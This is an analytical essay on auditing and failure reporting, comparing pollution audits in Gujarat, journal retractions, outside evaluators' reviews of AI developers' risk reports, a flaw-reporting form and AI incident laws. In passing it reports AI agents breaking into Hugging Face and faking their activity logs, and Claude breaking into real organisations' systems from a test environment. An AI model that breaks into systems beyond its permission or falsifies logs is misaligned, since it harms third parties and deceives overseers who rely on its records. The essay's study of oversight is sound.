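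Small differences in how a system treats different groups are perhaps the most neglected failures. There are exceptions, such as the travel company Skyscanner, which gave testers an example query for finding bias in its AI. But 68% of the companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, which a lender might use to build a credit-scoring model, had no reporting channel. Piao and colleagues didn't include the lenders, hospitals and employers that use such products, and a software supplier's promise wouldn't necessarily bind those organizations.

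Someone who wanted to test the biased hiring filter with 150 pairs of invented applications would therefore probably have to pay for the work themselves. The supplier or employer could treat the applications as a breach of its terms. If the researcher proved that the filter was unfair, the benefit would go to applicants who might never hear about the test.

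## Who pays auditors and what they may see

The researcher testing the hiring filter would have to pay for the test because nobody had asked for it. When someone else pays for a check, the source of the money can affect what the checker reports. The developer chooses and pays a hired auditor. A regulator or other third party picks an assigned auditor and pays it from a common pool, perhaps funded by a levy on every developer. An uninvited outsider, such as a journalist or a sleuth, has no agreement with the developer and so isn't strictly an auditor.

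| | Hired auditor | Assigned auditor | Uninvited outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The developer | A regulator or other third party | Nobody |
| Who pays | The developer | A common pool | Themselves, an employer or donors |
| What they can see | Whatever the agreement allows | Whatever the scheme's rules oblige the developer to show | Public material and the system's answers |
| What an unwelcome finding may cost them | The next contract | Little, if the developer can't influence assignments | A lawsuit or a ban |

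Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an honest but harsh report in the first year has a 40% chance of ending the contract, it costs the auditor an expected $320,000 in future income. If a false report has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $6.4 million to make lying unprofitable. With a 20% chance, $1.6 million would be enough. An assigned auditor doesn't lose the $320,000, so a much smaller penalty should keep it honest.

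Journals and universities have an even more direct conflict of interest, because they investigate their own papers and staff. A university that confirms fraud may have to repay grants, as Dana-Farber did, or defend itself against the accused scientist, as Harvard did. A journal that does so has to admit that it published something false. If they find nothing wrong, they face few consequences unless someone else later proves otherwise. This may partly explain why warnings about Diederik Stapel and Yoshitaka Fujii led to no action for so long.

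A university can also demand a scientist's notebooks and computer files, which an outsider cannot. An independent investigator would need the same power to do better. The ERROR project, which pays reviewers to check papers, is closer to a common pool, but it covers only papers whose authors agree.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

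Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the results of the pollution audits were unreliable. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that auditors often charged less for an audit than it cost to take the readings, so they probably skipped some of them.

Working with the regulator, the economists took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and moved a random half to a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

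- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

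If each false reading had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, an auditor who invented ten would have an 89% chance of at least one repeat visit.

Under the old system, 29% of readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported pollution below the legal limit but the repeat measurement was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a very low figure would look suspicious. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while Duflo and colleagues put the true figure at 59%.

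The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. It didn't make auditors completely honest. Under the old system, their readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the agency's, and the new system closed only 50% to 70% of that gap.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the factories that weren't paying them, so the improvement didn't come just from bringing in better auditors.

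A survey of all the factories about six months after the last audit found that pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit. Better auditing might have achieved little if nobody had been willing to act on the findings.

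Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy payments themselves helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The scheme would be hard to copy for AI partly because two evaluators could honestly disagree about whether a model would work against its developer. The Gujarat auditors measured something with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement. A second AI evaluator could still rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests on a saved copy of the same model. This would catch invented results but not a badly designed test, because the second evaluator would repeat the same mistake.

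### Who exposes corporate fraud

A listed company also pays the firm that audits its accounts. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed 10% of them and the SEC 7%. Employees exposed 17%, and the press and industry regulators 13% each.

Journalists see far less of a company's accounts than its auditors do, so access can't explain this ranking. Money may explain part of it. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often earn a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but employees elsewhere have little reward to offset the risk. Of the whistleblowing employees who were publicly named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure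 or had their responsibilities changed.

The 10% figure probably understates what auditors achieve. When an auditor makes a company correct its accounts before publishing them, there is no scandal to count, just as there is no incident to count when an AI developer fixes a fault early. Some people may also decide against fraud because they expect an audit.

### Designs for AI audits

AI policy has mostly assumed that companies will audit themselves or hire someone to do it, according to Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Outsider Oversight*, compares audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and identifies five choices that shape how well an audit works. Someone has to decide which systems to examine and why. The rules have to keep auditors independent, which depends partly on who selects and pays them. Auditors need access and protection from retaliation. They also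 need agreed standards and qualifications. Somebody then has to act on the results, for example by publishing them.

A narrow audit can make a product look better than it is. The facial recognition company Clearview AI boasted of perfect accuracy across demographic groups, using a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union, but this did not settle the legal disputes over how it had collected people's faces. A public examiner can also choose the wrong test. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition systems, but it began measuring differences between demographic groups only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. It found that the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

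Raji and colleagues also note that public inspections often start with a complaint, because regulators can't inspect everyone. Few applicants would complain about the biased hiring filter, so a regulator would be more likely to find the bias by choosing some systems at random and telling the auditor to compare groups of applicants.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a more recent design, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to test them, publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the full framework (Anthropic, 2026), evaluators would also be licensed, and complying with the federal rules would not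 by itself protect a developer from claims under state law.

Requiring evaluators to have a licence doesn't change the fact that developers hire them. Gujarat's old system also certified auditors and limited how long they could keep a client, yet more than a quarter of the readings were false passes. Published risk reports might help, because other experts could criticise a weak evaluation. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, since few organisations can evaluate an advanced model and one that knows a developer's systems well may do a better job the second time.

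### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit whose planned investigation led Anthropic's staff to their fourth incident, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts.

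In May 2026 METR criticised the evidence in a section of Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model, and it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. A reviewer with private information had found an error that readers of the report might not have been able to detect.

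In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misaligned models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

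The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback and did not change its conclusions.

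The reviewers weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which weakens their verdict. For illustration, suppose that someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a reviewer never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer would notice a high risk 90% of the time, a verdict of "low" cuts the chance to about 2%. If the reviewer would notice it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 11%.

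METR had much better access for two publications on 5 November about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

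*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions, which gave different impressions of how much AI sped up research. The public version described a marked gain that fell short of a doubling. Anthropic's private central estimate was a factor just under two. It thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower one.

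The private material was less reassuring than the public version on both the monitoring and the speed-up. Two examples don't establish how often this happens, because METR may be more likely to mention such a discrepancy than a withheld detail that made Anthropic look better.

METR's better access to Anthropic's internal information didn't give the public better evidence. In October, METR saw one internal document, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. In November, METR saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

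### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six evaluators and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted.

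OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR could find a failure itself through this work, which it could not do by reviewing a risk report.

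Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match the access Anthropic gives evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that its agreements with them are narrower than Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

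Non-financial ties could also make a reviewer reluctant to embarrass a company. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Funding on that scale could make an evaluator less reliant on any one developer's fees, but the evaluator would still need a developer's permission to read that developer's logs. A developer can therefore influence a hired evaluator by granting or withholding access, much as it can by paying a fee. By contrast, a factory in Gujarat couldn't dismiss its assigned auditor to get a better report.

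### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wants the law to require what Anthropic has so far done voluntarily. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies that build the most advanced models, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that an industry has influenced the rules or the regulator to its own advantage.

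The charge is plausible because large developers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than new rivals, and established companies would know the evaluators and have a say in what counts as a good test. Critics already had reason to look closely at Anthropic's proposals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays criticism that a draft federal bill leaked from the company would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a company's systems. Amodei replied that the matter could have been handled better, and pointed to costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as supporting state AI laws.

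However, a company trying to capture its regulator has little obvious reason to ask for a power to stop its own training. The rules are for frontier developers, so they would also burden Anthropic before most potential competitors. The more convincing worry is who would choose the evaluators. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank doesn't pick its supervisor. If Congress had a public body assign evaluators at random and pay them from a levy, developers would have less influence over the results. That would answer part of Sacks's objection and keep the testing.

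Developers would keep some influence. They would still employ most of the people who understand the systems, and current evaluators might help write the standards for future evaluators.

### What limits on access protect

Developers have good reasons, including security, not to show everything to everyone. Claude broke into real organisations' systems from a test environment that an outside firm had built. Anthropic then paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to adopt stricter precautions. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys in March and spent a large amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes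 nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

These risks are a good reason not to send copies of secret files to many small organisations, but a weaker reason to refuse access altogether, because evaluators can work in the developer's offices on its equipment, as METR's team now does at Anthropic. The risks also don't apply to much of the evidence an auditor might want to publish, such as how many harmful answers it found in a sample.

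Privacy is harder to protect when the evidence is users' conversations. An auditor who wanted to know how often a chatbot harms suicidal users would have to read some of the most personal messages people write. Removing names may not be enough, because the details of a long conversation can reveal who wrote it. The developer could let the auditor read a small random sample under strict confidentiality and publish only totals. Users who never agreed to share their messages might still object, even if the audit would help people like them.

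Trade secrets mostly affect what the public sees. Anthropic described the redactions in METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that believes the race to build stronger models is dangerous has both a safety reason and a commercial one to keep such information from rivals. But METR was assessing how fast AI was speeding up the company's research, so the evidence of risk was often the same information a competitor would want. Secrecy therefore tends to hide the evidence that outsiders would most need to check.

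Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers who examined the logs of the Hugging Face attack, argues for publishing more in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, which readers can assess only if they see the evidence. Companies also learn safety methods from each other's publications, because social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately. And if evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, it is harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

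Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and her team didn't publish the prompts or code behind its own investigation of the attack. The disagreement is therefore about how much to withhold and who decides. Her argument is stronger for evidence that would let another expert reach a different conclusion than for technical details that would mainly help a competitor train a better model, but outsiders can't tell which of these a redacted passage contains.

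Apollo's agreement with OpenAI tries to deal with this problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and employees' mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over what an employee's warning can reveal. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

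## Where reports go and what happens to them

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI determines whom Apollo tells about a failure and what it can publish. Most finders have no such agreement and have to choose a channel themselves, such as a journal's editor, a company's web form or a public website. The outcome depends partly on who receives the report, whether the receiver has an interest in rejecting it, whether the public can see it, and whether anyone has to reply to the finder.

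| Channel | Who receives the report | Interest in rejecting it | Can the public see it? | Is a reply owed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a journal | An editor, and often the publisher's staff | Yes, because the journal published the paper | Only if the journal publishes a notice | No fixed deadline |
| Complaint to a university | University officials | Yes, because they investigate their own staff | Rarely before the outcome | US rules limit the length of some inquiries |
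| PubPeer comment | Any reader, with an alert to the authors | The authors have one, but they don't run the site | Yes | No |
| AI developer's form or email address | The developer | Yes, because it made the system | Rarely | Depends on the developer's policy |
| AI incident database | The database's editors | Little | Yes, if the editors accept it | No |
| Report that the law requires from a company | A public authority | Little | Usually not | Not to the people harmed |

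### Twelve journals and 23 suspect trials

Bolland and colleagues ran a small experiment on private enquiries to journals. Since 2013 they had been reporting problems in 33 randomised trials by a research group in Japan, including implausible data, plagiarism and missing ethical oversight. Journals retracted ten of the trials. In November 2016 the team published its evidence on all 33, and the editor who published it had already alerted the other journals. Four months later nothing more had happened in public, so the team wrote to the 12 journals that had published the remaining 23.

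The academics contacted six of the journals, chosen at random, and Stephen Buranyi, a journalist who had written about scientific misconduct for the Guardian, contacted the other six. Journals that didn't answer got a reminder after three weeks and a second one three weeks after that.

Ten journals replied, after a median of 21 days. Only three answered the first email. Eight of the ten replies arrived within a day of the latest email, so most of the delay was spent waiting for a reminder.

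None of the replies met the team's preset standard for a very useful reply, which was to state what the journal had done and how far its investigation had got. Eight journals indicated that they were investigating, but only four said whether they had contacted the lead author, and only one said whether it had contacted the author's institution. Three promised to get back in touch, but none did within five months. The academics learned a little from five of their six enquiries, while the journalist learned nothing useful from any of his. One journal wrote only "We have no comment". In those five months, journals retracted one of the 23 trials and published no warning about the other 22.

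The evidence comes from only twelve journals and one research group. Two of the people who had made the complaints also rated the replies, though they didn't know who had sent each enquiry. The single retraction doesn't depend on their ratings. A Retraction Watch journalist happened to contact the same journals during the experiment and got slightly better results, with two very useful replies out of seven. One journal told Retraction Watch that it did not investigate misconduct, although it belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics.

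A much larger survey, *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025), found similar delays. The team reported 891 suspect papers to 206 journals between 2017 and 2024. By the end of April 2024, the journals had decided 263 cases (30%). They had retracted 152 papers, published expressions of concern about 75, corrected six and cleared 30. Only 13% of the papers got a decision within a year.

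Some of the letters were only weeks old, so the 30% will rise. But of the 187 papers the team reported in 2021, 96 still had no decision at least 28 months later. The estimated median wait was 38 months, taking into account papers still waiting as well as those already decided.

Journals confirmed a problem in 227 of the 263 decided cases (86%). They may have settled the clearest cases first, which would mean that a smaller share of the undecided papers have problems. Shivantha and colleagues doubt that this inflated the rate, because some straightforward cases remain undecided. Long waits are avoidable. *The European Journal of Contraception & Reproductive Health Care* decided 19 of its 24 cases and retracted 18 papers, while *Contraception*, which covers the same subject, decided none of its 11.

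The delays can affect patients, because doctors rely on guidelines that pool the results of many trials. Shivantha and colleagues describe a case in which guidance on a device used in caesarean sections changed only after a journal retracted the trial that dominated the evidence, five years after someone first raised concerns.

A final reply may also fail to address the complaint. Bolland, Avenell and Grey reported statistical irregularities in a group of pain trials (*Responses to concerns raised about publications don't address the concerns raised*, 2023). The journals addressed none of the concerns and planned no action on most of the trials, so readers of those papers would see no sign that anyone had questioned them.

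### Editors who cannot retract

The person who receives a letter may not be the one who decides what to do about it. *Correcting academic publications*, by Avenell, Grey and Bolland, quotes editors who wanted to retract papers but couldn't get their publishers to do it. One had approved a retraction long before and wrote, "I have no power I guess in this matter". Another asked a publisher to retract 11 papers, and five years later none had even a warning. A third blamed the publisher's lawyers.

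Staffing may explain some of the delay. In 2024 one publisher listed 30 research-integrity staff for 3,000 journals. In one large case, three researchers sent 535 emails about 300 papers in 76 journals and received replies to 35% of the emails.

Avenell and colleagues also summarise their 2025 study, with Andrew Grey as first author, of 172 randomised trials by one research group. Altogether, 888 reviews that pool the results of many trials had cited at least one of them. Five years later, journals had still not retracted most of the problematic papers, and many had no notice that a reader would find in an index of the literature. When a journal fails to act on one paper, hundreds of others can therefore rely on it because their authors had no reason to doubt it.

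Journals that receive a complaint about one paper rarely check the same authors' other work. *Ten Years later* follows about 300 publications by a group with multiple retractions. By April 2023, no publisher or university had assessed 91 of them (30%). Publishers and universities had assessed only 24 (8%) without a prompt from the researchers who raised the concerns. Thirty-two journals had published at least two of the papers, and none assessed the rest unprompted after hearing about one.

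In the same study, universities had reviewed 84 of the papers and decided that they needed no action from the journal, but publishers retracted 58 of them (69%). A university has more to lose than a publisher when one of its scientists turns out to have invented data, which could explain the difference. The two may also have been answering different questions, since a university usually asks whether someone committed misconduct, while a journal should ask whether the findings are reliable.

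Journals often reply to critics that they have followed the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics. In slides for the National Academies, Grey points out that publishers fund the committee and that their staff hold a majority of its governing posts. Its guidance has no timelines for resolving a concern, so a journal can comply and still take years. In 2023 a UK House of Commons committee recommended that publishers assess a concern and respond within two months.

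### Private letters against public comments

Paul Brookes's *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* compares public and private complaints about similar papers. From July to December 2012, Brookes ran an anonymous blog that documented problems in 274 papers. Legal threats forced him to close it in January 2013, before he could discuss another 223. His correspondents had also sent their allegations to journals, universities and funders. The complaints about the 223 papers stayed private because of the legal threats, not because Brookes thought those cases were weaker.

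By December 2013, journals had corrected or retracted 23% of the papers discussed in public and 3.1% of those reported privately. Journals generally had less time to act on the private allegations, which Brookes received between November 2012 and January 2013, and the papers involved were nearly three years older on average. Brookes also couldn't confirm that every journal had received the private allegations, and many journals have a policy of ignoring anonymous letters. These differences probably account for some, but not all, of the sevenfold gap.

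Publicity may work partly by helping editors connect cases. When journals acted on at least one paper from a laboratory in the public group, they went on to act on 62% of its flagged papers, compared with 27% in the private group. An editor who looks at a public page can see that other readers have found similar images in the same laboratory's work, which a private letter about one image doesn't show.

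A public comment still doesn't oblige anyone to act. When Aquarius and colleagues found flawed animal studies, one of them posted every problem on PubPeer under his own name and also reported it to the journal or publisher, yet correction rates were low. But readers who looked up one of those papers on PubPeer could at least see the criticism while the publisher decided what to do.

### One form for many AI developers

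A person who reports a flaw to an AI developer is in much the same position as one who writes to a journal about an error in a paper it published, because the report goes to the organization that released the work. Reports from people matter even where automated monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

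*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Many researchers who find AI flaws didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or couldn't tell which one applied. Developers often have two or three reporting addresses, each for a different kind of problem. Some researchers end up posting the flaws on social media, where attackers can read about them before anyone has fixed them.

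The systems also differ in what they accept. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of attack that use prompts and accepts three of them in its reward programme. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The forms range from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53 at MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems. A long form deters finders, but a short one can leave out what engineers need. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and whether the finder used the website, a programming interface or another company's product. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name.

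Longpre and colleagues' most serious finding is that a report usually reaches only the company the finder sent it to. Some ways of defeating a model's safety rules work on many companies' models, but there is little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors. If a finder tells one company about a flaw that affects six, the other five learn of it only if the finder reports it to them too or someone exploits it. Journals cause the same problem when they hear about one bad paper and don't check the others, and in both cases the finder has to do the coordinating.

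Some evidence is also legally risky to send. Many countries make it a crime to possess sexual images of children, including artificial ones, whatever the reason. A researcher who saved some of Grok's output to prove that its safeguards had failed could have broken the law, and few of the 12 systems give guidance on this.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built, is a single form for reporting any kind of flaw or incident in any AI system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the last is yes, the finder sees advice on which authority to contact and can't submit the material through the form. The other answers determine which questions follow. Only six of as many as 30 fields are compulsory. The finder can then download the report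 or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, in a format that their software can read and sort.

This mainly changes who receives a report. The finder no longer has to know the right address, and one submission can reach all six companies in the example above. FLARE-AI doesn't oblige anyone to answer or remove a developer's interest in dismissing a complaint. It doesn't publish reports or, by default, keep copies of them. Attackers looking for unrepaired flaws therefore have less to gain from breaking into it, but readers can't look up what others have found, as they can on PubPeer. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues changed the form in response, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

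### What the law makes companies report

The law can also require a company to report its own failures to a public authority. The EU's AI Act does this in two articles. Article 73 applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring and credit scoring. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

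Both depend on the Act's definition of a serious incident. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm has to have happened, so a near miss doesn't count.

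Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly explains that its duty to report incidents falls on every developer of a frontier model. The threshold is 10²⁶ calculations during training, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

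- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

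A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the last kind of incident can require a report before anyone is harmed.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act defined incidents by its own thresholds, such as death or serious injury to 100 people. The final version uses California's definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
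|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | No public report required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | No public report required |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised totals each year, from 2027 |
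| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A state office | 72 hours | The office's annual reports |

Under California's 24-hour limit, the developer must tell whichever authority is appropriate, which might be the police. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They submit these summaries confidentially.

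The first big test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at their developer, during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the law also requires that the deception show a materially greater risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is harder to meet.

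California's residents therefore learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An authority that receives no reports can't easily tell whether companies have had no qualifying incidents or have failed to report them. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also reports that, after the attack, OpenAI called on the state to strengthen SB 53.

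### Would a report have been due?

These laws apply differently to harm from ordinary products, such as the sexualised images of women and children that Grok produced from late December 2025. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would probably not have applied, because a general chatbot that edits photographs isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 would have applied if Grok's model counted as posing systemic risk. The images could then qualify as a serious incident if they involved a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which is plausible where children are concerned. In that case, xAI would have had to tell the AI Office, but not the people in the photographs.

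California would not have required a report. The images caused no physical injury. They came from a model doing what its users asked, so they involved neither stolen weights nor loss of control. They also fell far outside the definition of a catastrophic risk.

If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user who later died, the case would be clearer in the EU, because the Act covers deaths that an AI system leads to indirectly. The developer would have to report the death once it had reason to connect it to the chatbot, if Article 55 applied to the model. It might learn of the connection only from a lawsuit, since the family may not find the conversations until months later. California's law would again require nothing, because one death is well short of 50 and a bad answer in an ordinary conversation isn't a loss of control in any obvious sense. New York's law has the same gap because it uses the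 same definition.

The California and New York laws cover possible disasters and leave out almost all publicly recorded harm from chatbots. Legislators chose this scope deliberately, and other laws, including those on product liability and child protection, may still apply. But people who hear that companies must report AI incidents could easily assume that chatbot harms are included.

The invented hiring filter from earlier sections falls under Article 73, once the rules for high-risk systems apply. Unlawful discrimination against job applicants would breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, and the supplier would have to report it within 15 days of learning of it. If nobody has compared the groups, the supplier hasn't broken this rule by not reporting, although it might have broken its separate duty to monitor the system.

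### Channels for employees

A developer's own staff often know about a failure before any authority does, as when members of X's safety teams reportedly warned management about sexual images. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate.

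The largest developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports, and must send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Scientists who write to journals have no comparable right. The EU's general whistleblower rules, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act itself, also normally require the receiver to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

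An internal channel leaves the report with the organisation that has the strongest interest in rejecting it, and a monthly update can be a single sentence. But an employee who gets an empty reply still has a dated record that the company knew about the problem, and is protected if they report the problem to the attorney general.

The limits of SB 53's definition apply here as well. X's safety staff were warning about serious harm, but not about anything likely to kill 50 people. Older laws for workers who report illegal conduct might have protected them, because sexual images of children are illegal. Someone who thought a chatbot was giving poor medical advice, with no clear breach of law, would have less protection. So would an employee outside the safety teams who came across a catastrophic risk, at least under this part of the law.

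### What companies tell their investors

Publicly traded American companies also report to the SEC, the stock market regulator. Their filings are public and must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be held liable for misleading statements. Such disclosure can change behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that injuries fell at US mines after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

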